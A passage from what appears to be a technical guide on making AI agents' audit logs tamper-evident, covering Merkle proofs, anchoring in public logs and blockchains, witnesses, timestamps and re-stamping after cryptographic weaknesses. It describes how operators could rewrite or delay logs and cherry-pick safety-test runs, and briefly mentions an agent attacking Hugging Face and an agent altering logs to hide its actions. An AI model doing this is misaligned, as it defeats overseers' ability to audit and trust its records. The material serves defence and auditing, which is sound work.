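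The proof works only if the verifier has kept the old root. It cannot detect changes made before the operator handed over that root, and it cannot by itself reveal that the operator has shown another customer a different log. Crosby and Wallach stress that somebody must check, because an operator that knows nobody will examine a particular root can tamper freely with the records under it. Checking a random sample of roots will very likely expose regular tampering, provided the operator cannot predict the sample.

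### Proving that a search found everything

A customer who wants every record of one kind, such as all emails to external addresses, needs to know that the operator has left none out. With inclusion proofs alone, the operator can show that ten such emails are in the log, but not that the log contains no others.

Crosby and Wallach solve this by adding flags to the tree. The program that submits a record marks it, for instance as "external", and every inner node above a flagged record carries the flag too. The hashes cover the flags, so the operator cannot remove one later without changing the root. Suppose records 2 and 5 in the eight-record log are external emails. The operator shows those two and gives only a hash and an empty flag for each remaining part of the tree: record 1, records 3 and 4 together, record 6, and records 7 and 8 together. These parts and the two emails make up the whole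 tree, so the verifier knows that no other record carries the flag.

Nodes can also store other summaries of the records below them, such as the largest payment or the earliest and latest times. An operator that must keep certain records can use the same method to show that it deleted only other records.

This would help with the disputed email that was approved only in a chat window, because the operator has to show that the authorization server's log contains no matching grant. But the result depends on the flags being correct. Crosby and Wallach assume that the programs submitting records set them correctly, and a verifier who cannot read the records cannot check this directly.

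### A test on agent logs

Bindschaedler and colleagues tested the Flight Recorder in five configurations, starting with a plain JSON log and adding, one at a time, the fixed format, the hash chain, a Merkle tree for every 100 events, and the publication of roots on a blockchain. To test tamper detection, they took a log of 10,000 events and edited, deleted or reordered entries at ten positions, eight spread through the log and two at the very end.

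| Configuration | Median time per event (microseconds) | Bytes per event | Edits and deletions detected | Reorderings detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain JSON | 20.3 | 272 | none | none |
| Fixed format added | 6.0 | 476 | none | none |
| Hash chain added | 48.2 | 477 | at 9 of 10 positions | all |
| Merkle trees added | 48.8 | 512 | all | all |
| Blockchain publication added | 47.6 | 512 | all | all |

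With only the hash chain, the check missed changes to the last entry. Changing an earlier entry creates a mismatch with the hash stored in the next entry, but no entry follows the last one. Adding the Merkle tree let the check detect these changes because the tree had recorded the last entry's hash when the system sealed the batch. No configuration raised a false alarm.

Sealing adds little time or storage to a log. In measurements by Bindschaedler and colleagues, the full system takes about 48 microseconds and 512 bytes per event, while a plain log takes 20 microseconds and 272 bytes. Sealing therefore adds about 27 microseconds and 240 bytes, although the paper describes the totals as the added amounts. For the whole March log, the full system would need about five seconds of computing at the median speed and 51 megabytes of storage. Every hundredth event takes longer, about 4 milliseconds,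 because the system then builds a tree. Preparing the blockchain transaction raises this to about 30 milliseconds, which is still short compared with the time an agent spends waiting for a mail server or a language model.

The evidence on tampering is narrower than the table suggests. Bindschaedler and colleagues generated almost all the events with a program. They used their only real data, 38 events from five runs of a coding agent, to check speed but not tamper detection. The simulated attacker also didn't recompute the later hashes. An operator that did would pass a check of the chain, and Zhang concedes that someone with full control of the machine can rebuild a Merkle tree as well. The perfect score therefore depends on storing the sealed hashes where the attacker can't change them.

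Using 10,000 events also helped. They divide evenly into batches of 100, so the last event always belonged to a finished Merkle tree. In a running system, up to 99 of the newest events are not yet in a finished tree, and only the hash chain protects them.

### Lost records and compromised machines

The newest records are also the easiest to remove undetected. If somebody deletes the last 40 of March's 100,000 records, the remaining 99,960 still form a valid chain. The Flight Recorder combines each batch's root with the previous batch's root, which exposes a batch missing from the middle but not one missing from the end. A verifier who holds the final record count will notice the loss.

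In Schneier and Kelsey's scheme, the machine writes a closing entry and then erases its key, so an intruder who arrives later cannot cut the log short and forge a new closing entry. A log without a closing entry is suspicious, though a crash could also leave it unfinished.

Sealing does not preserve the records themselves. If the operator loses its payload storage and has no other copy, the verifier can still confirm that somebody committed to 100,000 records but can never learn what they contained. The operator therefore needs a backup of the payloads and of any random numbers used in the commitments. Missing logs are a practical problem in investigations of AI agents. Kuan told Zorz in an interview that Hugging Face could retrieve only some of the logs of the agent that attacked it in July 2026 and took roughly 17,600 actions in five days.

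The hardest case is a machine that an intruder already controls, because its false entries receive valid hashes, links and signatures. Schneier and Kelsey conclude that no security measure can protect entries written after the takeover. If the machine has a fast and reliable connection to a trusted computer, they recommend sending each entry there as soon as the machine writes it. Otherwise, the operator has to decide how often to send the log based on how often it expects a break-in.

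The interval matters because an intruder may also be able to rewrite entries the machine has not yet sealed and sent. Bindschaedler and colleagues assume one event per second, so a batch of 100 fills in under two minutes. The agent in the running example averages one action every 27 seconds, so the same batch would stay open for about 45 minutes, and for much longer on a quiet night. The operator of such an agent would do better to seal the log every minute or two, whether or not the batch is full.

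## Anchoring the log where the operator cannot rewrite it

An operator that holds the only copy of a sealed log can rebuild it. In the toy log of eight records, if the operator changes the recipient's address in record 5, the disputed email, the root changes from 20 to 83. The operator can then sign 83 with its own key, and every inclusion proof from the new tree will pass.

The log's root has to go somewhere the operator cannot later alter it, before the operator has a reason to change the records. Engineers call this anchoring. As Brömme notes, an append-only log inside the operator's own systems may reveal tampering, but the verifier still has to trust the operator. Moving the log to a more secure server doesn't help if the operator also controls that server. The simplest anchor is the customer's own mailbox, if the operator sends the root there on 31 March.

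### Two verifiers with two roots

If the operator sends the root to each verifier separately, it can present a split view, showing different people different versions of the same log. Suppose it sends root 20 to the customer and root 83 to a regulator. Both roots carry valid signatures, and each verifier receives inclusion proofs that match its own root. An expert working for the customer would find the real recipient in record 5, while the regulator would find the altered one.

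Consistency proofs don't expose the trick, because the operator can extend both versions. Say the log grows to twelve records and the four new ones combine to 51. The customer computes 3 × 20 + 7 × 51 = 417, which gives the new root 17. The regulator computes 3 × 83 + 7 × 51 = 606, which gives 06. Each new root correctly extends the one its verifier already held.

The two verifiers can expose the trick by comparing roots. Two signed roots for the same number of records should be identical, so a mismatch shows that somebody with the operator's key signed two different logs. If the customer has a root for eight records and the regulator has one for twelve, they can ask for a consistency proof between the two. With a real hash function, the operator cannot produce one. *Transparent Logs for Skeptical Clients* adds that a dishonest operator has to keep the two versions separate forever, because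 each verifier will accept only a log that extends the version it has already seen. Sending a verifier the wrong version even once would expose the operator.

Zhang cautions that this protection requires at least two independent verifiers who compare roots. An operator's customers may not know one another, and some may be competitors who don't want to reveal that they use the same agent, so they need a common place to check the roots.

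### How Certificate Transparency works

The largest system of this kind checks website certificates. A certificate is a signed statement that a cryptographic key belongs to a particular website, and browsers rely on companies called certificate authorities to issue certificates only to the rightful owners. In 2011 attackers broke into the Dutch authority DigiNotar and used its keys to issue hundreds of false certificates. Engineers responded with Certificate Transparency, which makes certificates public so that website owners can find false ones. Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025) explains that the system lets people detect a wrong certificate after it is issued, but does not directly prevent it from being issued.

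A certificate typically passes through these steps:

1. The authority sends a preliminary version of the certificate to several public logs, which independent organizations run.
2. Each log returns a signed promise to add the certificate within a fixed time, currently at most 24 hours.
3. The authority attaches the promises to the final certificate. Many browsers reject a certificate that lacks promises from at least two logs.
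4. Each log adds the certificate to its Merkle tree and signs the new root.
5. Monitors, which are programs that read every new entry, alert website owners to certificates in their names.

The operator in the running example could use a public log in the same way, submitting the roots of its own log instead of certificates. If it published a root and a record count every hour, the customer and the regulator could look up the same entry and see the same root, without either having to know that the other exists. The public log would hold no emails, but the record counts would still reveal how busy the agent was.

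To check the email of 6 March, the verifier needs two inclusion proofs, one linking the record to the operator's root and another linking that root to the root of the public log. The first contains at most 17 hashes, and the second contains about 30 if the public log has a billion entries. Together they take up roughly 1.5 kilobytes.

Certificate authorities have a strong incentive to use the logs, because a website whose certificate fails in major browsers loses most of its visitors. Nothing comparable forces an AI operator to publish its roots. A customer can create some of the same pressure by stating in the contract that it will treat a record as missing unless the operator can prove that the record lies under a published root.

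### Witnesses and monitors

Publishing the roots in a public log requires trusting the company that runs it, which could also show different versions to different people. According to Zhang, Certificate Transparency relies on "gossip" to catch this, in which outside parties exchange the roots they have received. Newer designs add witnesses, which are independent organizations that co-sign a log's roots.

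A witness stores the last root it signed. When the log produces a new root, the witness requests a consistency proof and signs the root only if the proof shows that the new log extends the old one. Verifiers reject any root that has too few witness signatures.

With five witnesses and a minimum of three signatures, a split view requires three signatures on each of two conflicting roots, or six in total. At least one witness must therefore sign both, which an honest witness would refuse to do. In general, if there are *n* witnesses and verifiers require *k* signatures, the log's operator needs at least 2*k* − *n* dishonest witnesses. Raising the minimum from three to four out of five increases that number from one to three, but then the operator can't publish an acceptable root while two witnesses are offline.

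Witnesses take few resources to run because they handle only roots and short proofs. They don't read the entries, so they will co-sign a log full of false certificates as long as no existing entry is changed or removed. Monitors are responsible for finding the false entries.

### Public logs for software and AI

Sigstore, an open-source project for signing software, runs a public log named Rekor. Each entry records that a particular identity signed a file with a particular hash. According to NVIDIA's *Rekor v2 Signing*, this prevents anyone from producing a signature and then hiding it. Sigstore lists NVIDIA's NGC catalogue, where AI models have been signed since July 2025, as one of its deployments. A company that downloads a signed model can check that it received the file the publisher signed, but the log entry doesn't record what the model does afterward.

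Sigstore announced a redesigned log in *Rekor v2 GA* in October 2025 and promised to add witnesses soon. Its *Releases* lists witnessing as enabled in an update the following month. The new log collects entries in batches, so submitters wait a few seconds. Its managers start a new log from time to time and freeze the old one, and they advise users to store the inclusion proof they receive when they submit an entry.

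Most users do not yet benefit from the redesign. Sigstore's *rekor evolution* reports that the public service will keep the first version as its default "for the foreseeable future". The second version requires changes to signing and checking software, the coming move to quantum-resistant signatures will require more, and Sigstore would rather not disrupt its users twice. An operator that wants the stronger guarantee therefore has to opt in to the second version.

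The IETF has extended the idea to signed statements of any kind, under the name SCITT (Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust). It published the architecture as a proposed standard in June 2026. Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues describe the process in *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains*. An issuer signs a statement and sends it to a "transparency service". The service checks the signature, applies its published admission rules, adds the statement to its log and returns a receipt (a signed inclusion proof). Anyone who knows the service's public key can check the receipt offline.

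This suits AI records because the statement can contain a hash in place of a large or sensitive file. The operator could register each hourly root as a statement, possibly with several services so that the customer and the regulator can each choose one they trust.

Birkholz and colleagues call a split view "equivocation" and require every service to use a data structure that prevents it. They don't specify the method, but they mention trusted hardware, agreement among several computers and cryptographic evidence as possibilities. Even when an operator uses SCITT, a verifier should therefore ask how that particular service prevents split views. Registration proves only that the issuer made a statement, and the statement may be false. An issuer can also register some statements and withhold others, so Birkholz and colleagues advise verifiers to reject any statement without a receipt from a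 service they trust.

Standards work for AI agents has only begun. In late November 2026, IETF's *Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust (scitt)* listed 39 related documents from outside the working group, and more than a dozen of them concerned AI agents. They included competing formats for recording agents' actions and a proposal for logs that contain only hashes. Nearly all were individual drafts, which have no official standing. The specification for how software communicates with a transparency service was still with the IETF's editors.

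Apple already uses a public log to protect users of its AI. When a request is too demanding for a phone, Apple's Private Cloud Compute runs it on Apple's servers. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* explains that researchers generally cannot verify a cloud service's promise not to log users' data, and that a new software version could start recording the data without their knowledge. Apple therefore lists the software for these servers in an append-only public log. According to Apple's announcement, which Willison (2024) quotes, a user's device will send data only to a server that can prove it runs publicly listed software.

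Like the browser in Certificate Transparency, the device rejects anything that is not in the log. If Apple built a special version of the software to spy on one person, it would have to list that version publicly. Researchers might not be able to examine it immediately, though. In the text ComputerBase reproduces, Apple promises to publish each version within 90 days of its entry in the log, or sooner if the relevant software updates are available. The log covers only the software, so it cannot help a user prove what happened to a particular request.

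### Comparing the anchors

Bindschaedler and colleagues compare five arrangements, from no anchor to a public blockchain, a ledger that many computers maintain together so that none can rewrite it alone. A timestamp authority is an outside service that signs a hash together with the time.

| Anchor | Whom or what the verifier must trust | Who can verify | What survives if the operator fails |
|---|---|---|---|
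| None | The operator | The operator | Nothing |
| Signed digest | The holder of the signing key | Anyone with the public key | The digest, if the verifier received it |
| Public log | The log's operator | Anyone with the proof | The entry, if others have copies |
| Timestamp authority | The authority | Anyone with the authority's certificate | The timestamp, if others have copies |
| Blockchain | The network's continued operation | Anyone with the proof | The published root |

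A signed digest is a signed root or hash. It takes almost no resources to produce, but whoever holds the key can sign a second one. Amazon's cloud service, for example, supplies digests for its customers' activity logs. These can help a customer in a dispute with somebody else, but Bindschaedler and colleagues point out that they don't help in a dispute with Amazon.

A timestamp authority doesn't prevent split views either. It signs any hash it receives, so an operator could obtain valid timestamps for both 20 and 83 on the same day. A public log makes both visible to anyone who looks, and witnesses reduce the need to trust the log's operator.

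The last column covers only the anchor. The records and inclusion proofs still need a backup, which somebody other than the operator should hold.

The choice depends mainly on whether the parties can agree on an intermediary in advance. Bindschaedler and colleagues think that a hash chain on storage that nobody can overwrite is enough for an internal audit. They say a public log or timestamp authority may be simpler and cheaper than a blockchain where two organizations have already agreed on an auditor. They think the case for a blockchain is strongest in disputes between parties who have not agreed on a neutral intermediary. The customer in the running example has a contract with the operator that can name a public log, so they don't need a blockchain. Rival governments might find it harder to agree on an intermediary.

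### The fork test

In the blockchain version of the Flight Recorder, the operator keeps the records, and its software sends a transaction after each batch. A program of about 30 lines on the blockchain stores the batch's root, a link to the previous root, the batch number, the sender's address and the time.

To test whether this exposes a split view, Bindschaedler and colleagues recorded a log, anchored its roots, and used a separate recorder to create a second version that branched off from the first. They compared the second version's roots with the anchored ones, and repeated the test for ten branching points. The check caught all ten forks with the anchor but none without it, even with a hash chain and Merkle trees, because each version was valid on its own.

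The perfect score follows from the design, because a batch that differs in even one record has a different root, and the comparison can fail only if somebody finds a hash collision. Two verifiers who compared signed roots would also have noticed the fork, and the experiment did not include a public log or a timestamp authority, so the score of zero does not show that only a blockchain would have worked.

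It also assumed that the verifier knew which blockchain address to check. Anyone can write to a public blockchain, so a dishonest operator could anchor two logs from two addresses and give each verifier a different one. Bindschaedler and colleagues propose that the operator announce its official address separately, for example in a signed document. If that address later publishes two roots for the same batch, the first counts and the second is evidence of misbehavior. Verifiers don't have to agree on an intermediary, but they still have to agree on an address in advance.

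### The cost of a short window

An anchor protects only the records that came before it. Until the next anchor, the operator or an intruder on its machine can rewrite records added since the last one without leaving a trace. More frequent anchors shorten this period but cost more.

Transactions on Ethereum, a large public blockchain, cost money in proportion to the computing they need, measured in units of "gas". Bindschaedler and colleagues ran 100 anchoring transactions on a test network, which used an average of 91,800 units each. They assumed a price of 30 billionths of an ether, Ethereum's currency, per unit of gas and $2,500 per ether. At those prices, one anchor costs about $6.89 (91,800 × 0.00000003 × $2,500), and the 1,000 anchors for 100,000 events cost $6,885.

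Secondary networks process transactions more cheaply and settle the results on Ethereum. At an assumed price 3,000 times lower than Ethereum's, the same 1,000 anchors cost $2.30. Fees change constantly, so these figures are only illustrations. Many secondary networks also rely on a single operator to order transactions. If that operator fails or refuses a transaction, users can submit it through Ethereum, but until the anchor is recorded, the AI system's operator can still rewrite the log entries it would cover.

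In the table, the costs fall and the window grows as each anchor covers more events. Bindschaedler and colleagues assumed one event per second. The March agent acts far less often, so its windows are much longer.

| Events per anchor | Anchors for 100,000 events | Window at one event per second | Window for the March agent | Cost on Ethereum | Cost on a secondary network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
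| 10 | 10,000 | 10 seconds | 4.5 minutes | $68,850 | $22.95 |
| 50 | 2,000 | 50 seconds | 22 minutes | $13,770 | $4.59 |
| 100 | 1,000 | 1.7 minutes | 45 minutes | $6,885 | $2.30 |
| 500 | 200 | 8 minutes | 3.7 hours | $1,377 | $0.46 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 17 minutes | 7.4 hours | $689 | $0.23 |

At the same assumed fees, anchoring every minute throughout March instead of once per batch would cost the operator about $102 on a secondary network and $307,000 on Ethereum. Anchoring every hour would cost about $1.70 and $5,100.

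How short the window should be depends on who might tamper with the log. Daily anchors would have fixed the record of 6 March weeks before the customer complained, but an operator that noticed the mistake within minutes could have altered the record before the next anchor. An agent or intruder trying to hide its own actions may also alter the log within minutes. Brömme suggests immediately anchoring important events, such as approvals, data transfers and permission changes, and anchoring routine messages in periodic batches.

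### Late and missing anchors

An operator can also delay an anchor on purpose to get more time to rewrite the log. If something embarrassing happens at 10:20, the operator can hold back the 11:00 anchor, rewrite the record and publish the new root at 14:00. The log will pass every later check of its hashes. Bindschaedler and colleagues list this strategic delay among the limits of their system, and say that an outsider has to watch whether the anchors arrive regularly.

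The watcher needs a schedule to compare the anchors with. The operator and customer could agree on one anchor per hour, including hours in which the agent does nothing, since otherwise the operator could pass off a delay as a quiet period. They should also agree in advance on what a late anchor means. If the operator blames an outage, the customer can check whether other users were able to publish to the public log or blockchain at the time. Even during a real outage, the operator could rewrite the records that are not yet anchored, so the verifier should give those records less weight.

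### When nobody reads the log

In September 2025 the internet company Cloudflare learned that Fina, a Croatian certificate authority, had issued twelve certificates without permission for 1.1.1.1, the address of a Cloudflare service that millions of devices use to look up websites. An attacker with one of these certificates, its secret key and the ability to intercept traffic could impersonate the service to some users. Fina said it had issued the certificates for internal testing and destroyed the keys. Cloudflare found no evidence of misuse but could not verify that Fina had destroyed the keys.

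All the certificates had been in public logs. Fina issued the first in February 2024, about eighteen months before anyone reported the problem. It had revoked some within minutes, but three were still valid when the problem was reported, one of which had been valid for more than three months. A post on the forum Hacker News mentioned the problem on 1 September 2025. Cloudflare's staff then misjudged two reports submitted through its program for security researchers, and only responded on 3 September, after a message to a public mailing list.

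Cloudflare was unusually well placed to notice these certificates because it runs its own public logs and a monitoring service that warns customers about unexpected certificates. It gave three reasons for missing them. Its system did not send alerts for certificates issued to IP addresses, it filtered alerts too poorly for staff to keep up, and because of the noise, Cloudflare had not turned on alerts for all its own domains.

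Luck also played a part, because Fina could have left the certificates out of the logs. Browsers require certificates to be logged, but most programs that use the 1.1.1.1 service do not, so unlogged certificates would still have worked for any of those programs that trusted Fina. Once Cloudflare started looking, it used the logs to list nine of the certificates within 15 minutes of declaring an incident, and later to find all twelve and when each was issued. Without the logs, it would have had to rely on Fina for that list.

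Customers had the same trouble with noise. Yang and Nakarikanti, in *Certificate Transparency Monitoring is now generally available*, report that Cloudflare watches the logs for more than 650,000 customer domains. Routine renewals generated so many alerts that one customer switched the feature off everywhere and said, "I wasn't even actually reading them by the end." Cloudflare now records the key of every certificate it orders for a customer. When a certificate appears in a public log, the monitor compares its key with those records and sends an alert only if none matches.

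An AI operator's customers would need similar automation, since nobody will check 744 hourly roots by hand. Somebody also has to pay for it. Bindschaedler and colleagues suggest, but have not built, a scheme in which operators deposit money on the blockchain and anyone who proves tampering can claim it.

Monitoring an agent's log is harder in one respect. Cloudflare can recognize a suspicious certificate because the website's name is public, but a monitor that receives only roots cannot tell an ordinary hour from one in which the agent sent a confidential file to a journalist. It can raise an alert when an anchor is late, the record count falls or a new root does not extend the old one. To detect the email of 6 March, it would need to read part of the record or compare the log with someone else's list of deliveries, such as the mail gateway's.

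## Proving when a record existed, and keeping the proof valid

A public log records roughly when each entry arrived, but the verifier has to rely on the log's clock. A trusted timestamp provides separate evidence, from outside the operator, that some data existed by a given time. Suppose the agent sent the disputed email at 10:20 on 6 March 2026, and the operator sealed that hour's records at 11:00. The operator may have to prove in 2030 that the 11:00 root existed that morning.

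### Stamping a hash

Adams, Cain and colleagues (2001), in *Internet X.509 Public Key Infrastructure Time-Stamp Protocol (TSP)*, set out the standard method, which engineers usually call RFC 3161. It works as follows:

1. The operator hashes the signed root and sends the hash to a timestamp authority, together with the name of the hash function and a large random number called a nonce.
2. The authority checks that it accepts the hash function and that the hash has the right length. It may not examine the hash in any other way, and it never receives the data.
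3. The authority adds the time, a unique serial number, the policy it works under and, optionally, the accuracy of its clock. It copies in the nonce and signs everything with a key that it uses only for timestamps.
4. The operator checks the signature, the hash and the nonce, then stores the result, called a token. If somebody on the network had replayed an old reply, the nonce would be wrong.

In 2030 the verifier hashes the signed root again, compares the result with the hash in the token, and checks the authority's signature. It must also check whether the authority's certificate was valid on 6 March and whether it has since been revoked. If the authority closed down, tokens from before the revocation remain valid. If somebody stole its key, the verifier can't trust any token signed with that key, because the thief could sign any date. When the revocation list gives no reason, the verifier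 has to reject all the tokens. To guard against theft, Adams and colleagues suggest that the authority keep a record of every token it issues, or that the operator get a second token from another authority.

The timestamp covers the operator's signature as well as the root, so the operator also can't blame the signature on a later key theft. If an operator regretted signing the March root and claimed that a thief had signed it with a key stolen in May, the timestamp would show that the signature existed two months before the reported theft.

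Clock accuracy matters when two events are close together. Suppose the authorization server gets a timestamp token for an approval at 10:02:11 and the mail gateway gets one for the delivery at 10:02:15. The order of the tokens is certain only if the gap is larger than the two clocks' margins of error combined. The approval token therefore came first if each margin is one second, but if each is three seconds, the verifier can't tell unless both tokens came from one authority that guarantees their order.

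### Linked timestamps and OpenTimestamps

A dishonest timestamping service can sign a false date. In 1991, Stuart Haber and W. Scott Stornetta proposed a remedy in which the service links all its customers' hashes in a chain and regularly publishes the latest link where many people will keep a copy.

With the toy hash from the earlier examples, suppose the service's last link is 40 when the operator submits the root 20. The new link is 3 × 40 + 7 × 20 = 260, which becomes 60. Another customer then submits 11, and the link becomes 57, which the service prints in a newspaper. If the operator later bribes the service to replace 20 with 83, the two links become 01 and 80, and 80 doesn't match the 57 in the newspaper. The service has no secret key that a thief could use to backdate a stamp. But it can rewrite links it hasn't yet published, so a service that prints a link once a week can prove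 a date only to within a week.

Decentralized Thoughts' *The first blockchain or how to time-stamp a digital document* (2020) reports that the company Surety has used the method since 1995, and includes photographs of Haber with a hash printed in the *New York Times*. Haber and Stornetta, in *Cryptographically Secure Digital Time-Stamping to Support Trust Management*, say that the security depends on one-way hash functions and the continued availability of certain hash values. A verifier in 2030 would therefore need the old newspaper, or a reliable copy, as well as the operator's stamp.

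OpenTimestamps, which the programmer Peter Todd announced in 2016, timestamps records with the Bitcoin blockchain instead of a newspaper. The operator's software appends a random number to the file's hash, hashes the result and sends the new hash to several servers. Each server combines many users' hashes in a Merkle tree and puts the root in one Bitcoin transaction. The operator later downloads the hashes that connect its file to that transaction, and a verifier can check them against its own copy of the blockchain.

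Todd explains that the stamps are free because any number of them can share one transaction. The operator could therefore stamp all 744 hourly roots in March without paying a fee. A server replies within about a second, but the operator must rely on the server until the transaction is in a block. The software uses several servers because one might fail to get the stamp into a block, but no server can backdate a stamp.

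Bitcoin timestamps are much less precise than a timestamping authority's. The network accepts a block whose stated time is up to two hours in the future, or earlier than the previous block's. An operator that needs the exact minute and doesn't want to depend on one authority can get both kinds of timestamp for the same root.

### Legal weight in the EU

The EU's eIDAS regulation, which covers electronic signatures and related services, gives some timestamps special legal force. *Trust Services*, the version of these rules retained in UK law, reproduces the relevant article. Under that article, a court may not reject a timestamp solely because it is electronic or not "qualified". A qualified timestamp also creates a presumption that its date and time are accurate and that the data has not changed, but not that the record is true. Anyone who disputes the date therefore has to produce evidence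 against it. According to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, the presumption applies throughout the EU.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/1929* (2025) specifies standards that providers of qualified timestamps can follow to show that they comply. The standards require providers to keep their signing keys in certified hardware, scan for vulnerabilities every quarter and test their defenses against a simulated attack every year. Algorithms and key expiry dates must conform to a list that the EU's cybersecurity certification group has endorsed. A provider may use other practices but then has to demonstrate compliance itself.

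*Mandato* (Racioppi, 2026) applies these stamps to AI agents. The design places a program between the agent and its tools, records each permitted or refused action in a hash chain, and regularly stamps a Merkle root. It starts with ordinary RFC 3161 stamps and would later use qualified ones. The system is still being built, and Racioppi has published a test plan but no results. Racioppi acknowledges that an operator could suppress records before the next stamp, and proposes stamping more often or having another party co-sign the log.

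### When the record was made

A timestamp proves only the latest time at which a record could have been created (Casatta, 2016). To show the earliest time too, the operator can include a public value that nobody could have predicted, such as the hash of the latest Bitcoin block. If the first record of the hour contains the hash of a block from 10:00, every later link in the chain depends on that hash. A timestamp at 11:00 then shows that the operator built this part of the chain between about 10:00 and 11:00, allowing for the imprecision of Bitcoin's clock.

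The two limits apply to when the record was sealed, not to the event it describes. The operator could have written a false entry in February and copied it into the chain on 6 March. But it could not have sealed the whole hour in advance, and it had at most an hour after the email to invent a record that fitted.

In a test, a public value can also be used to set the model's random choices. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, and a program can derive those choices from a starting number called a seed. If the seed comes from a new Bitcoin block, the transcript depends on a number that didn't exist before that block. An auditor who is allowed to run the model can repeat the test with the same seed and compare the transcripts, provided the operator's software gives the same output each time.

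### Ten stamps, one result

Timestamps also don't prevent an operator from preparing several versions of a record and choosing one later. Suppose a model has a 20% chance of passing a safety test on any one run. The operator runs the test ten times, timestamps each result separately and shows a customer only a passing result. The chance of getting at least one pass is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%, and both that result and its timestamp would be genuine.

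The operator could fake a result without running the test by timestamping ten invented scores, waiting for an outside laboratory to publish its own score, and revealing only the closest match. The timestamp authority would not notice, because it doesn't see the data and, under RFC 3161, must not name the requester in the token. If the operator adds a different random number to each score before hashing it, nobody else can tell that the ten timestamps are related.

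The customer can prevent this by requiring the operator to register a single log before the first run. In the registration, the operator identifies the model by its hash, states the test version, the settings, the number of runs and how the runs determine the score, and names the one log in which every run will appear. The operator sends the signed registration to the customer, because otherwise the operator could register ten logs and later mention only one.

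The operator then adds a numbered entry when each run starts and another when it ends. If the registration allows one run, only run 1 counts, even if run 7 was the first to pass. If it allows ten, the operator has to reveal all ten results, even if eight are failures. A run that started but has no result counts as a failure, so the operator gains nothing by deleting a result. Consistency proofs show that nobody has removed an entry. The customer learns the scores without seeing the test questions or the model's answers.

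The operator could still rehearse outside the log and start the official run only when it expects a pass. Using a random seed that isn't known at registration helps prevent this. If the registration says that the seed will come from the first Bitcoin block after noon the next day, every run of the registered model on the registered test with that seed will give the same result, so repeating the run is pointless. This requires software with reproducible output. It also doesn't stop the operator from rehearsing with different models and registering the one that does best, which may be legitimate development or training for the test.

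### Renewing old stamps

A token's signature can become insecure as keys expire, computers get faster and mathematicians find better attacks. Once forging an authority's signature becomes practical, anyone can produce a token dated 6 March 2026 for any root, and a verifier can't tell it from a genuine one.

Adams and colleagues therefore recommend stamping a token again before this happens. The operator collects the old token, the authority's certificate and the revocation lists from the time, hashes them together and gets a new stamp with a stronger algorithm. The new stamp proves that the old token existed before anyone could forge it. The operator has to repeat this whenever the newest signature is close to becoming unsafe.

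One new stamp can renew many old ones. The operator can put the tokens for all 744 hours of March in a Merkle tree with ten levels and stamp only the root. To prove the date of one hour's records later, the operator supplies that hour's old token, the new token and the ten hashes that connect them.

A weakness in the hash function requires a different fix. If an attacker could find a second record with the same hash as an old one, a new stamp on the old hash would not show which record the operator had originally sealed. The operator has to rehash the records with a stronger function, rebuild the tree, and stamp the new root together with the old evidence. To do this, it must still have all 100,000 records.

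The most common kind of attack on hash functions only finds collisions, so it is less urgent for old evidence. It doesn't let the attacker match a record that somebody else has already sealed, and an operator that discovers such an attack in 2030 can't use it to replace a record whose hash it published in 2026. The operator could use the attack to cheat on new records, so operators should stop using the hash function immediately and rebuild the old trees soon afterward.

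### The weaknesses reported in December 2026

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased AI models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics, so they existed before anyone found them. The companies did not name the affected algorithms. They said there was no immediate threat to the public and that the findings did not affect the US standards agency's (NIST's) post-quantum standards, which are designed to withstand future quantum computers. Both companies plan to move their own systems to post-quantum methods in the first half of 2027.

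The US government has not identified the algorithms either, according to *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* (Paoletto, 2026). The National Security Agency did tell operators of sensitive government systems to remove several unapproved methods. But *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) notes that the agency's guidance doesn't describe those methods as broken and suggests larger versions of established algorithms, such as 3,072-bit RSA, as a stopgap. An operator therefore can't use the list of unapproved methods to work out which of its old signatures are weak.

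ML-DSA, one of NIST's post-quantum signature standards, is based on mathematical structures called lattices. In November Anthropic reported a new quantum attack on some lattice problems. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a group of outside cryptographers, found that the attack needs vastly more computation against the current standards than earlier attacks do. Those earlier attacks are already far beyond practical reach. The group expects the new attack to improve but recommends continuing the move to post-quantum methods. NIST (2026) also assessed Anthropic's results and remains confident in its standards.

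### What to renew in the audit chain

Only a few people know which algorithms are affected, so the operator should sort its evidence by the kind of mathematics it depends on. Many current signatures and some zero-knowledge proofs rely on elliptic curves.

| Part of the audit chain | What it rests on | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Record hashes, hash chains, Merkle trees, inclusion and consistency proofs | Hashes alone | Keep the records and proofs |
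| Commitments made by hashing a random number with the data | Hashes alone | Keep the random numbers |
| Linked timestamps | Hashes and surviving copies of the published links | Keep copies of those links |
| OpenTimestamps proofs | Hashes and the computing work behind Bitcoin's blocks | Download any unfinished proofs |
| The operator's signatures on roots | Signatures | Stamp the old ones, then sign new roots with a post-quantum key |
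| RFC 3161 and qualified timestamps | The authority's signature | Stamp again, with certificates and revocation lists |
| Public logs' signed roots, witness signatures and receipts | Signatures over a hash tree | Stamp again and keep the inclusion proofs |
| Ethereum anchors | Signatures of the senders and of the computers that approve blocks | Stamp the root and the transaction record elsewhere |
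| Signed reports from trusted hardware | The chip's signature | Stamp now, since an old chip may be unable to use a new algorithm |
| Zero-knowledge proofs | Elliptic curves in some systems, hashes alone in others | Stamp old proofs and keep the hidden data, so that a new system can prove the fact again |

Bitcoin also uses elliptic-curve signatures, to authorize payments. But someone who forged a payment could not change the date of an old block without redoing the computing work for that block and all the later ones.

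The operator should timestamp the old evidence before signing anything again, because a new timestamp preserves what the old signatures can still prove. A new signature on an old log proves only that the operator endorses the log now. The timestamp should come from a service that uses hashes alone or a post-quantum signature, because one from the old system could have the same weakness as the old signatures.

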